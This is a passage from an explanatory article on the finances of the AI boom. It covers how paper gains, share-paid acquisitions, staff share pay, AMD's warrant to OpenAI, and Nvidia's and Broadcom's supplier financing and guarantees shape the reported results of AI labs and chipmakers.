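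In the example, Tarn borrowed $10m and ended up owing the investor shares worth $25m, so it recorded a loss of $15m. The charge behind most of Anthropic's net loss arose in the same way. Nolan reports that it came to $72.4bn in the first half of 2026. By the end of September it had reached $94.3bn, more than twice all the revenue Anthropic has ever had from customers.

The charge measures a cost to Anthropic's other owners, even though no cash left the company. Amazon's loan let it take shares at far below their later price, so the other owners give up a larger part of the company than they would have if Anthropic had waited and sold shares at the later price. But Anthropic would have given up just as much by selling Amazon ordinary shares on the day of the loan, and its accounts would not have shown this loss. The charge is therefore a poor guide to whether Anthropic is a good business,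 and a poor way to compare it with a company that raised its money by selling shares.

If the notes converted at the offer price of $83, Anthropic would record a final charge of about $22bn in the fourth quarter. The debt would then disappear from its accounts, and changes in its share price would no longer affect its profit.

Cape Fear Advisors describe the investor's gain as a charge to the issuer, and point to about $40bn of charges between OpenAI's operating loss and its net loss as a sign of this effect. The description fits notes but not most shares, because a company does not normally revalue its own ordinary or preferred shares. When Amazon's preferred shares in Anthropic rose by tens of billions in the second quarter, Anthropic recorded no matching loss. The paper gains therefore don't cancel out when the profits of investors and labs are added together, so combined profits rise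 with the labs' valuations even if customers spend nothing more.

### What paper gains change

Paper gains do not provide cash to build data centres. Alphabet's cash flow statement for the first half of 2026 starts with net income of $174.8bn and subtracts $135.8bn of gains on securities. After other adjustments, operating cash flow was $84.9bn. In the same six months Alphabet raised $49.6bn by selling shares and $56.2bn by borrowing. The $84.8bn share sale it announced in June seems to have included a $40bn programme of gradual sales, under which it had sold no shares by the end of that month. Most of the tax on the gains is not yet due either, because a company generally owes it only when it sells the securities.

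Paper gains change the ratios that investors use. The price-to-earnings ratio divides a company's share price by its yearly earnings per share, and a low ratio suggests the shares are cheap. Alphabet's shares closed at $324.89 on 28 October. Its second-quarter earnings of $9.11 a share, multiplied by four, give a ratio of 9, which would be a bargain for a company growing this fast. The same calculation with third-quarter earnings of $2.12 a share gives 38. Without the gains and losses on Alphabet's shareholdings, the ratios are 28 and 30, so the share price relative to earnings from its actual business hardly changed.

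Professional analysts generally make this correction, and some companies do it for them. Nvidia reported net income of $59.7bn for the quarter to 26 July 2026 under standard rules and $54.0bn on its own adjusted measure, compared with $58.3bn and $45.5bn for the previous quarter. The adjusted measure excludes gains on its stakes in other companies, according to the finance chief's commentary of November 2025, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Nvidia's operating income is almost identical on both measures, so these gains must explain nearly all of the difference. They made up 22% of net income in the earlier quarter and 10% in the later one. A large paper gain in one quarter can hide growth in a company's own business in the next. Nvidia's net income grew by only 2% between the two quarters under standard rules, but by 18% on the adjusted measure.

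Nvidia's profits may swing much more in future because its stakes in its customers have grown. Francis, in *Is there an AI bubble?*, puts those stakes at $99bn on 26 July, up from about $7bn a year earlier. Most of that increase probably came from new purchases, since the gains in the two latest quarters come to less than $20bn after tax.

Paper value also appears in figures that readers expect to be cash. Alphabet reported $242.5bn of "cash, cash equivalents, and marketable securities" at the end of June, almost double the figure six months earlier. The total includes $80.0bn of SpaceX shares that Alphabet could not yet sell. Without them, the total was $162.5bn and the half-year increase was about $36bn instead of $116bn.

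The effect on borrowing depends on the borrower. Alphabet's long-term debt doubled to $98.2bn in the first half of 2026, but that was only 15% of shareholders' equity, the recorded value of the owners' stake in the company. Without the half year's gains on its shareholdings, the figure would have been about 18%. The difference would not worry a lender, who would look mainly at Alphabet's cash earnings.

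Paper gains matter far more to a company that borrows against its shares, as SoftBank has done for years with its stake in the chip designer Arm. Suppose an investor's stake rises from $50m to $100m and it borrows $40m against it, on condition that the loan never exceeds half the stake's value. It now has $40m in cash to spend, whereas it could have borrowed at most $25m against the original stake. But if the stake falls to $70m, the limit drops to $35m. The investor must then repay $5m from other cash or sell some of the shares while their price is falling.

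## Paying with shares instead of cash

A company whose share price has risen can use that gain to pay for things without spending cash or borrowing. It issues new shares and gives them to the owners of a business it wants to buy, to its staff, or to a customer in return for orders. Existing shareholders bear the cost because they then own a smaller percentage of the company.

### Buying a company

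Suppose Tarn, the invented company, has 60 million shares at $10 each and wants to buy a rival with 10 million shares at $20 each.

1. The two boards agree what each company is worth. That gives an exchange ratio, here two Tarn shares for each of the rival's.
2. Shareholders vote, if the law requires it, and regulators review the deal.
3. Tarn creates 20 million shares and swaps them for all of the rival's. The rival's former owners now hold 25% of the combined company.
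4. Tarn becomes responsible for the rival's debts, which still need repaying in cash.

If Tarn's price falls between signing and completion, the rival's owners receive less value, because the exchange ratio is fixed. Some contracts fix the dollar value instead, so Tarn must issue more shares if its price falls. After completion, both groups of owners share any further fall.

This gives companies with overpriced shares a reason to buy other companies. Shleifer and Vishny (2003) set out the theory in *Stock Market Driven Acquisitions*. They assume that managers know better than the stock market what their companies are worth, and that managers of overpriced companies swap their shares for less overpriced assets. The table shows what happens to Tarn's owners if Tarn is really worth $300m, half its market price, and buys the rival for $200m.

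| What the rival is really worth, $m | Gain or loss to Tarn's owners if it pays in shares, $m | If it pays in cash, $m |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | +75 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | −100 |
| 50 | −37.5 | −150 |

In the top row, the combined company is worth $500m, or $6.25 a share, so Tarn's owners hold $375m instead of $300m and the rival's owners lose $75m. In the middle row, both companies are overpriced by the same proportion, and nobody gains. Paying in shares therefore benefits the buyer's owners only if the buyer is more overpriced than the target. According to Shleifer and Vishny, the rival's managers might still accept a bad swap if they plan to sell their shares soon or the buyer rewards them for agreeing.

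The evidence on how buyers fare when they pay with shares is mixed. Loughran and Vijh (1997), in *Do Long-Term Shareholders Benefit from Corporate Acquisitions?*, studied 947 American acquisitions from 1970 to 1989. Over the following five years, buyers that merged by issuing shares did 25% worse than comparable companies, while those that made cash offers directly to shareholders did 62% better. This fits the theory that companies pay with shares when their shares are overpriced, but the share-financed deals might simply have been worse. Savor and Lu (2009) tested this in *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?* by looking at bidders whose share offers had collapsed for unrelated reasons. Those bidders later did worse than the ones that completed their purchases, so buying with overpriced shares had apparently helped the buyers.

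Other studies found evidence to the contrary. Fu, Lin and Officer (2013), in *Acquisitions driven by stock overvaluation*, found that overpriced buyers paid so much for their targets that the buyers' shareholders did not benefit. Eckbo, Makaew and Thorburn (2018), in *Are stock-financed takeovers opportunistic?*, found that buyers used more shares when the target was well placed to judge what those shares were worth. A buyer trying to pass off overpriced shares would use fewer in that case. Overpricing probably explains some share deals, especially near market peaks (AOL's purchase of Time Warner, agreed in January 2000, is the usual example), but it is a poor default explanation.

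On 2 February 2026 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX had bought his AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) reports that xAI's owners were to receive 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, with SpaceX valued at $1 trillion and xAI at $250bn. They therefore received about a fifth of the combined company. Domain-b's *SpaceX Acquires xAI in Record-Setting $1.25 Trillion Deal* reports that some xAI executives could instead take about $75.46 a share in cash, the value of 0.1433 SpaceX shares at the merger price of roughly $527.

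Musk ran both companies, and neither was listed, so neither had a stock market price. The ratio between the two values mattered more to the owners than their size, because the swap would have been equally fair if both companies were worth half as much. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, with much of that revenue coming from Musk's other businesses. If xAI was more overpriced than SpaceX, the bottom row of the table describes the position of SpaceX's owners, and the deal was a poor use of expensive shares.

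SpaceX listed in June and raised $75bn at $135 a share. That price valued the company at more than twice the $780bn that the research firm Morningstar thought it was worth, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). SpaceX then used its shares to buy Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, at a valuation of $60bn. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) dates the completion to 14 August. Paying in cash would have used four-fifths of what SpaceX had just raised. Share deals therefore help to pay for data centres indirectly, by leaving the buyer's cash free for construction.

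SpaceX may soon do a much larger deal of this kind. Parekh, citing the Financial Times, reports that directors of SpaceX and Tesla are negotiating a merger and its exchange ratio. Musk has 84% of the votes at SpaceX and 20% at Tesla, so Tesla's other shareholders have good reason to examine the ratio closely.

OpenAI's best-known purchase using its own shares is io, the hardware company that the former Apple designer Jony Ive helped to found. OpenAI announced the deal in May 2025 and completed it that July. Press reports valued io at about $6.5bn, but OpenAI already owned 23% of it, so it paid only about $5bn in shares. That was less than 2% of OpenAI at its $300bn valuation at the time. In September 2026 OpenAI bought a camera company, Glass Imaging, for more than $300m, according to *OpenAI buys camera startup Glass Imaging for over $300m* (Constantin, 2026). Even if OpenAI had paid entirely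 in shares, those shares would have been about 0.04% of the company at its March valuation of $852bn.

If the value of the combined SpaceX and xAI had halved from $1.25 trillion after the merger, xAI's former owners would have lost $125bn and SpaceX's original owners $500bn. If SpaceX had instead borrowed $250bn and paid cash, the sellers would have lost nothing and SpaceX's original owners $625bn. By accepting shares, the sellers therefore took on a fifth of the risk. xAI's lenders are owed the full amount in either case. Ive and the other sellers of io have more protection, because they took their shares when OpenAI was worth a quarter of its November 2026 valuation.

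### Paying staff

Technology companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares, which employees usually receive in stages over about four years. The company records the shares as an expense, based on the share price on the day it promised them. It adds that expense back when it calculates operating cash flow, as it does with depreciation.

If Tarn paid $10m of its $70m running costs in shares, its operating cash flow would rise from $25m to $35m and its free cash flow from −$65m to −$55m. Its profit would not change. Tarn would get the same result by selling 1 million new shares to investors at $10 and paying its staff with the proceeds, except that the $10m would appear as external funding. Share pay in effect raises money from employees, but free cash flow includes that money as if it had come from customers.

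Many companies buy back shares to keep the total from growing, which uses cash. According to its 2024 annual report, Meta buys shares on the market and also keeps some of the shares due to staff, paying the employees' income tax in cash. Neither payment reduces its free cash flow, because companies record both as financing.

| Meta, 2024 | $bn |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 91.3 |
| Capital expenditure | 39.2 |
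| Free cash flow as reported | 52.1 |
| Free cash flow minus the $16.7bn share pay expense | 35.4 |
| Free cash flow minus the cash needed to keep the share count level | about 22 |

The last row is an estimate. Meta spent $30.1bn on buybacks and $13.8bn on employees' tax, a total of $43.9bn, but its share count fell by only about 27 million, or 1%. At an average price of around $500, retiring those shares cost about $13.5bn. The other $30bn offset shares issued to staff. That is nearly twice the expense Meta recorded for paying staff in shares, because its share price had risen a lot since it promised many of those shares.

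Investors disagree about which figure to use. Dividing Meta's future cash flow by a share count that already allows for future awards counts their cost once, so deducting the expense as well would count it twice. But taking the $52.1bn at face value and assuming a constant share count leaves the cost out. Meta could afford the buybacks in 2024, but by October 2026 it was selling new shares, so sales to investors as well as awards to staff now dilute existing shareholders.

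Share pay matters more at the labs, where cash is scarcer relative to wages. Anthropic's share pay came to about $2.2bn in the first half of 2026, or 13% of revenue. If the company had paid that in cash, its free cash flow would have been about $1.2bn instead of $3.45bn.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share pay averaged about $1.5m per employee and equalled 46% of its revenue that year. That is about $6bn on revenue of $13.1bn. If OpenAI had paid its staff entirely in cash, its cash outflow in 2025 would have been around $14bn instead of about $8bn.

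Employees can't pay their bills with shares in a private company, so the labs arrange for investors to buy some of them. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6bn of shares at a $500bn valuation. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was planning a similar sale at a valuation of at least $350bn. The company receives no money from these sales. But the $6.6bn was slightly more than OpenAI's share-based pay for the whole year, so outside investors in effect paid a large part of its wage bill.

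If the share price halves, employees first lose half the value of the shares they have kept. The company must then issue twice as many shares to provide the same pay. For OpenAI, $6bn in shares is about 0.5% of the company at $1.25 trillion and about 1% at half that price, a dilution its owners could easily bear. The greater danger is that employees stop wanting the shares, or that investors stop buying them from employees. OpenAI would then have to find billions more in cash each year to keep its researchers, when raising money had become harder.

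### Giving shares to a customer

On 5 October 2025 Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, gave OpenAI a *warrant*, which is a right to buy shares later at a set price. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) contains the terms. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, or $1.6m for the lot. It earns them in stages:

- The first batch becomes available after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 series chips, and the last after purchases reach six gigawatts. (Companies measure these orders by the electricity the chips use.)
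- AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the highest of which is $600.
- OpenAI must meet other technical and commercial conditions, which AMD has not published.
- Any shares that OpenAI hasn't earned by 5 October 2030 are cancelled.

OpenAI committed to buying only the first gigawatt. Purchases by approved third parties also count towards the total, so a cloud company could pay for the chips while OpenAI earned the shares.

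AMD calls the warrant "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply contract. Under American accounting rules, a seller that gives shares to a customer normally treats them as a price cut and deducts their value from revenue as it delivers the goods. If chips with a list price of $100 come with $20 of shares, the seller reports $80 of revenue, even though it collects $100 in cash. AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes too.

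The rules normally require AMD to value that discount on the day of the grant, when its share price was far lower. Later changes in value can still affect profit. According to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), AMD told investors in November 2026 that revaluing its customer warrants had a large effect on its profit under standard rules but none on its adjusted profit or free cash flow. Free cash flow therefore makes AMD look better, as it does for an employer that pays in shares.

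If AMD's share price rises, OpenAI could cover a large part of the cost of the chips by selling its AMD shares. AMD expected the deal to bring in well over $100bn, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $28bn per gigawatt, computing equipment for six gigawatts would cost $168bn, though not all of that would go to AMD. The table assumes that OpenAI has earned all 160 million shares and sells them at the price shown.

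| AMD share price | Value of the shares, $bn | Share of a $100bn bill | Share of a $168bn bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $164.67, just before the deal | 26.3 | 26% | 16% |
| $233.42, half the price on 2 November 2026 | 37.3 | 37% | 22% |
| $466.84, 2 November 2026 | 74.7 | 75% | 44% |
| $600, the highest target | 96.0 | 96% | 57% |

MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake* gives the price before the deal, and EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026) gives the price for November 2026. At $600 a share, OpenAI would get back at least half of what the chips cost, and perhaps nearly all of it. The money would come from whoever bought the shares on the Nasdaq.

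However, OpenAI needs the cash first, because it earns shares only after deliveries. AMD began volume shipments of the chips in the third quarter of 2026, with OpenAI among the customers. The shares are also an unreliable way to pay a bill. AMD's share price fell from about $566 to $466.84 over two trading days at the end of October and start of November, cutting the value of 160 million shares by $16bn.

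AMD had about 1.63 billion shares outstanding in April (AMD, 2026), so the full warrant would leave OpenAI with 8.9% of the enlarged company. In February 2026 AMD granted Meta a warrant on very similar terms, also for 160 million shares, according to Boardroom Alpha. Together the two customers could end up with about 16% of AMD, a substantial stake for its existing owners to give up. Warrants can help customers who are short of cash, but Meta could easily have borrowed the money for its chips. AMD was also using warrants to win large buyers away from Nvidia.

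The deal was arguably worthwhile for AMD's shareholders. AMD's shares rose by about 24% on the day it announced the deal with OpenAI, which added roughly $64bn to its valuation, while the 160 million shares OpenAI could receive were worth about $33bn at the new price. Because of the deal's targets, OpenAI also gets the whole stake only if AMD's shares do very well. The weak point is that investors raised the share price because they expected OpenAI's orders, and the higher price then helped to pay for those orders. A supplier that buys a stake in its customer has a similar problem, but it spends cash.

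If AMD's price halved from its November level to about $233, the shares OpenAI had already earned would lose half their value, and any batches with higher price targets would be out of reach. OpenAI's chips would cost it far more than it had expected. It could pay the difference with money from its customers or investors, or stop buying after the first gigawatt. If it stopped, AMD's shareholders would lose the remaining orders as well as half the value of their shares.

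## When suppliers finance their own customers

AMD gave its customer shares. Nvidia and other sellers of AI computing more often use cash, credit or a guarantee. A seller that gives a customer any of these so that the customer can buy from it is providing *supplier finance*. If the seller's money comes straight back to it as sales, the arrangement is a *circular deal*.

### A ledger for two firms

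A hypothetical chipmaker pays $10m for shares in a new lab that has no other money. The lab spends the $10m on chips that cost the chipmaker $3m to make. The chips wear out within a year, and the lab has no other costs. The table shows the first year's results if the lab's customers pay it nothing, $5m or $10m.

| $m | Customers pay 0 | Customers pay 5 | Customers pay 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's revenue | 10 | 10 | 10 |
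| Chipmaker's profit | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Chipmaker's free cash flow | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Change in chipmaker's cash | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Lab shares on chipmaker's books, at cost | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lab's revenue | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Lab's profit | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Lab's assets at year end, all cash | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| New money the lab needs for next year's chips | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The chipmaker's figures are the same in every column until it revalues its shares in the lab. Its free cash flow is positive even though its bank balance fell, because free cash flow leaves out the purchase of the shares. If the lab has no customers, the chipmaker must write off all $10m, which turns its $7m profit into a $3m loss.

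Adding the two firms' profits together gives −$3m, $2m or $7m, which is what the customers paid minus the cost of making the chips. Money moving between the firms cancels out. The useful measure is therefore how much of the lab's buying its own customers pay for:

**coverage = (cash from the lab's customers − its other running costs) ÷ its spending on computing**

Coverage in the three columns is 0%, 50% and 100%. At 100%, the lab can buy next year's chips itself, and the chipmaker's investment helped it start sooner. At 0%, the chipmaker must put in another $10m every year to keep making the same sale. A sound lab that is growing fast will often have coverage below 100%, because it buys computing for customers who will pay next year. It therefore matters whether coverage is rising or falling.

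The chipmaker's worst case depends on whether it had another buyer. If the chips would otherwise have gone unsold, it loses the $3m they cost to make. If someone else would have paid $10m in cash, it also loses the $7m profit. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so it risks relatively little by financing a customer when it has chips to spare, but for much of 2026 it had more buyers than chips.

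### Nvidia's stakes and rental promises

Nvidia spent $58.1bn on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, up from $4.95bn in the same months of 2025, according to Osmonbekov (2026), *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*. The purchases equalled 20% of its $293.6bn revenue for the period, up from 3% a year earlier.

It is hard to say how much of Nvidia's revenue those share purchases paid for. Some of the money went to companies that don't buy Nvidia's chips. But a dollar spent on shares can pay for more than a dollar of chips, because a specialist cloud company that puts up $20m of its own money may be able to borrow another $80m.

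The money often passes through a third company. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10bn in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5bn, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30bn of computing from Microsoft. Microsoft buys many of its chips from Nvidia. The two investments would cover at most half of Anthropic's commitment. Anthropic received part of the money in its February 2026 funding round, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

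Nvidia also promises to rent computing from companies that buy its chips. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes a $6.3bn order under which Nvidia must pay until April 2032 for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others. In mid-2026 Nvidia made this a standard offer to selected specialist cloud companies. They buy its equipment, and it commits to renting capacity from them, typically for six years. They can take the capacity back if another customer offers more. Nvidia's quarterly report for the period to 26 July 2026 puts these commitments at $36bn. Nvidia pays nothing while demand is strong, but could owe the full $36bn if demand disappears.

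The simplest kind of supplier finance is letting a customer pay later. Nvidia gives some creditworthy customers between 90 days and a year to pay for large data centres. The amount customers owed Nvidia rose 64% in the six months to July, to $63.1bn, while its quarterly revenue rose about 41%.

### The guarantee in Ohio

Nvidia's largest promise concerns a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI will be the tenant. It works as follows:

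1. SB Energy, a developer that belongs to SoftBank, builds and owns the campus. OpenAI leases 4.25 gigawatts of it for 20 years, in nine phases.
2. Nvidia's guarantee on each phase takes effect when the lease on that phase starts. Nvidia expects the first to start in its 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028.
3. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, SB Energy must look for another tenant at the same rent. If it finds none, it must try to sell.
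4. Nvidia pays the gap between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers, up to $105bn across all the phases.
5. OpenAI must repay Nvidia.

If the minimum for one phase were $12bn (an invented figure) and SB Energy recovered $7bn, Nvidia would owe $5bn. The real minimums are not public, so outsiders know the most Nvidia could lose but not the likely loss.

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares the arrangement to a car lease in which a third party promises that the car will keep a certain value. The comparison explains the calculation in step 4, but the title separates buildings from rent too sharply. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia describes its support as covering defined parts of the lease and power payments as well as a residual value. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults, and the guarantee ends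 early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) reasonably concludes that the guarantee substitutes for the credit rating OpenAI lacks.

OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia is worth little, since Nvidia would be collecting from a company that had just failed to pay its rent. State of AI also points out that the site would be hardest to rent out in the circumstances that trigger the guarantee. If OpenAI couldn't pay, other labs would probably be cutting back too, and nobody has ever had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of this size.

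In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. Nvidia expects each generation of chips there to bring in $150bn to $200bn of revenue. At its current margin, that would leave at least $112bn after production costs. One generation would earn more than the guarantee could cost, as long as someone pays for the chips. In August, Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with several investment firms that hope to provide more than $500bn for AI infrastructure, and it may also guarantee part of the value of some of those projects.

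Nvidia's other guarantees are growing faster. Osmonbekov reports that the company's total reached $118bn in the quarter to October. Excluding the Ohio campus, it was $13bn, up from $3.5bn in July.

### From $100bn to a signed contract

Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI have produced several much larger numbers than the ones the companies signed.

| Date | What the companies or press announced | Amount |
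|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A letter of intent for Nvidia to invest in OpenAI in stages | Up to $100bn |
| February 2026 | Nvidia's part in OpenAI's funding round | $30bn |
| July 2026 | Press reports of a guarantee for the Ohio campus | About $250bn |
| 14 August 2026 | Press reports of a smaller guarantee | Under $120bn |
| 17 August 2026 | The signed guarantee | Up to $105bn |

Under the 2025 plan, Nvidia would have invested the $100bn gradually as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. The plan was a letter of intent, which usually doesn't oblige either company to go through with a deal. Nvidia's shares still rose on the news, and by November Fortune was calling the plan a commitment. In December Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the companies still hadn't signed a definitive agreement. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said Nvidia probably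 wouldn't invest the full $100bn because OpenAI was preparing to go public.

Nvidia did not pay even the $30bn all at once. In the quarter to 26 April, during which OpenAI closed its round, Nvidia bought about $17.9bn of shares in private companies, so it cannot have paid the whole sum by then. At the end of July it still had to make $25bn of promised investments in various companies.

The guarantee shrank too, from $250bn to $105bn over about a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia* (2026). Alan Howard, an analyst at Omdia, said Nvidia had been "sticking their neck out a bit too far" and had made investors nervous (quoted in Patrizio, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, 2026). Part of the cut came from narrowing the deal to half the site, and Nvidia has an option to guarantee the rest later.

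Critics who add up the headline figures are counting money that never moved. That doesn't mean Nvidia's support for OpenAI has shrunk. Nvidia replaced a non-binding plan to invest $100bn with a $30bn investment and a binding guarantee of up to $105bn. The investment puts Nvidia's cash at risk now, but Nvidia would have to pay on the guarantee only if OpenAI defaults, possibly many years from now.

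### Notes instead of rent

Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, lends more directly to its customer Anthropic. Under an agreement dated 31 March 2026, an Anthropic subsidiary leases chip equipment from Broadcom for quarterly rent. Anthropic can pay up to $42bn of that rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo quotes a clause under which no amount drawn on a note will "be paid in cash", so Anthropic can use the notes only for this rent.

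At 9% annual interest, compounded quarterly, $1bn of rent would grow to about $1.56bn if Anthropic left it unpaid for five years. If Anthropic used the whole $42bn, it would owe nearly $4bn in interest after one year. The rate is 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period.

Broadcom gets a claim on Anthropic instead of the cash it would normally get. Anthropic gets computing without reducing its bank balance, and rent it pays in notes doesn't reduce its operating cash flow either. A reader who applies the coverage test to Anthropic's free cash flow should therefore count that rent as spending, to avoid mistaking Broadcom's credit for money from customers.

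Broadcom has also promised to protect lenders on another set of leases. Forkast reports that separate companies arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone borrow to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and that Broadcom guarantees the value behind about $30bn of the safest part of that debt. If this is on top of the notes, Broadcom's exposure to Anthropic could be about $72bn. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of potential conflicts of interest from the loan. One obvious conflict is that Broadcom, as a large creditor, may care more about being repaid than about keeping Anthropic supplied.

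### Money released in stages

Google and Amazon hold back part of the money they have promised Anthropic until it reaches certain targets. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that in April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to another $25bn, with $5bn up front, and that Anthropic committed to spending more than $100bn with Amazon's cloud business over ten years. Amazon's later payments depend on units of computing capacity. Google can tie $30bn of its funding to Anthropic's revenue. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the targets in the contracts it published.

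Google invests its $30bn if Anthropic's customers are paying, so revenue is likely to cover much of Anthropic's spending already and the money speeds up growth. If revenue disappoints, Google can keep the money when Anthropic would need it most. Amazon invests its $20bn as Anthropic takes on more computing, whether or not customers want it. This is closer to a supplier financing its customer's purchases, although even the full $20bn would pay for no more than a fifth of what Anthropic has promised to spend.

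OpenAI has a similar deal with Amazon. When OpenAI announced its February funding round, Amazon agreed to invest $50bn, of which $35bn depended on further conditions, and OpenAI agreed to spend another $100bn on Amazon's cloud over eight years.

### When the seller can count it as a sale

American accounting rules allow a company to book revenue from a customer it has funded. The seller can generally do so once the customer controls the goods, if the customer will probably pay and the deal has commercial substance, meaning that it changes the cash each side can expect in future. A seller that signs a sale and an investment together, as parts of one bargain, must assess them together.

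If the chipmaker pays $10m for lab shares that are worth $8m, the extra $2m is a discount on the chips and comes off its revenue, as the value of AMD's warrant does. The chipmaker can argue that it paid a fair price if other investors bought the same shares at the same price, but that argument is harder to make when suppliers provide most of the money in the round.

If the seller controls the customer, it must combine the two firms' accounts and leave out sales between them. In the ledger, the combined firm would report revenue of 0, $5m or $10m, which is what the outside customers paid. These accounts would be the most informative, but suppliers keep their stakes small enough to avoid having to combine accounts. Nvidia, for example, states that it doesn't control the infrastructure financing firms in which it has invested.

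The only real purpose of a sham round trip is to create revenue. Smith gives the example of two start-ups that secretly agree to buy advertising from each other so that both can show investors rising sales. He calls this completely illegal because the companies colluded in secret, but says something a little like it can happen legally and by accident. In 2005 the SEC charged Time Warner over its AOL business, which had given other companies the money to buy advertising they would not otherwise have bought. Time Warner paid $300m to settle.

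The AOL case depended on whether the buyers wanted the goods and whether investors could see who was paying. The chip deals easily meet the first test, since the labs have been short of computing power and use what they buy. Disclosure has been less consistent. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found eighteen relationships, only four of which both sides named. Eight were named only in Anthropic's filing, four only in the partner's, and two in neither. Akamai, which runs a global network of servers, disclosed a commitment of about $11.6bn from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. A company can legally leave out a relationship it judges too small to matter to investors, but such omissions make the money much harder to follow.

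A deal can be legal and public but still poor. The deal in the first column of the ledger breaks no rule if the chipmaker disclosed its investment and honestly expected customers to appear.

### Whether the loop matters

Nvidia responds to the charge of circular financing: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That is correct about who pays, but it doesn't explain where OpenAI gets the money.

The stronger defence is that supplier finance is old and usually harmless. General Motors set up a lending business in 1919 so that more people could buy its cars. The loans came back as car sales, but the sales were real because most buyers repaid from their wages. Those wages came from outside the loop, just as the labs' customers are outside it. Smith distinguishes this kind of *vendor financing* from round trips, and sees two risks to investors in AI's circular deals, which are that revenue could mislead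 them and that the companies' fortunes depend on each other.

Nvidia can also point to buyers that don't need its financial help. The large cloud companies and similar buyers accounted for $60.1bn of its $107.6bn of data centre sales in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The remaining $47.5bn, from specialist cloud companies, industry and other businesses, grew much faster, by 195% in a year. This group includes most of the companies that Nvidia helps to finance, though some of the chips that the large cloud companies buy are for labs that Nvidia has also funded.

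James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed". If AI spending falls, it loses sales and its stakes in its customers lose value. Its guarantees would add a third exposure, since customers would start to default at the same time. Nvidia earned $65.3bn in the quarter to October, so it could survive large losses on its stakes. Smaller suppliers may be less able to.

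Supplier finance may also do harm before anyone defaults, by making demand look larger than customers could support on their own. Nvidia's promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119bn in April to $279bn in July and $390bn in October. If some of the orders behind those promises depend on Nvidia's money, its suppliers are building factories partly because Nvidia is confident in its customers. Nothing goes wrong if the labs' revenue catches up, but if it doesn't, the financing will have made the excess capacity larger.

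### Coverage at Anthropic and OpenAI

Neither lab publishes all the figures used in the coverage formula. A rougher version divides revenue by all costs, including computing. When a lab's costs exceed its revenue, this version always overstates coverage compared with the full formula.

| Lab and period | Revenue, $bn | Costs, $bn | Share that customers cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–June 2026, cash | 16.3 | 12.9 | 127% |
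| Anthropic, July–September 2026, operating costs | 17.0 | 17.5 | 97% |
| OpenAI, 2025, cash | 13.1 | 21.1 | 62% |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026, operating costs | About 12.5 | About 26 | 48% |

The cash rows assume that customers paid during the period for what they bought. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue is a quarter of the $50bn annualised figure it gave investors in September. Some operating costs use no cash. Excluding the donation charge raises Anthropic's third-quarter figure to 109%. Excluding share pay would put OpenAI's figure at about 62%, if that pay took the same fraction of revenue as in 2025.

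On these numbers, Anthropic's customers paid for roughly everything it used in 2026, which is strong evidence against the idea that its revenue is circular. Some of those customers are start-ups spending investors' money, and Anthropic may have paid some rent in Broadcom's notes, so the true figures are probably lower. Suppliers have still invested a great deal in Anthropic. Seven of them agreed to invest $26.0bn at the price of its public offering, according to Cape Fear Advisors. But most of the money investors have given Anthropic was still in the bank at the end of September.

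OpenAI's customers cover between half and two-thirds of its costs, and suppliers have filled much of the gap. Nvidia and Amazon together promised $80bn of the $122bn round that closed in March. Even excluding the conditional $35bn, they provided just over half of the rest. OpenAI therefore resembles the middle column of the ledger, and its position will worsen if its computing bills rise faster than its revenue.

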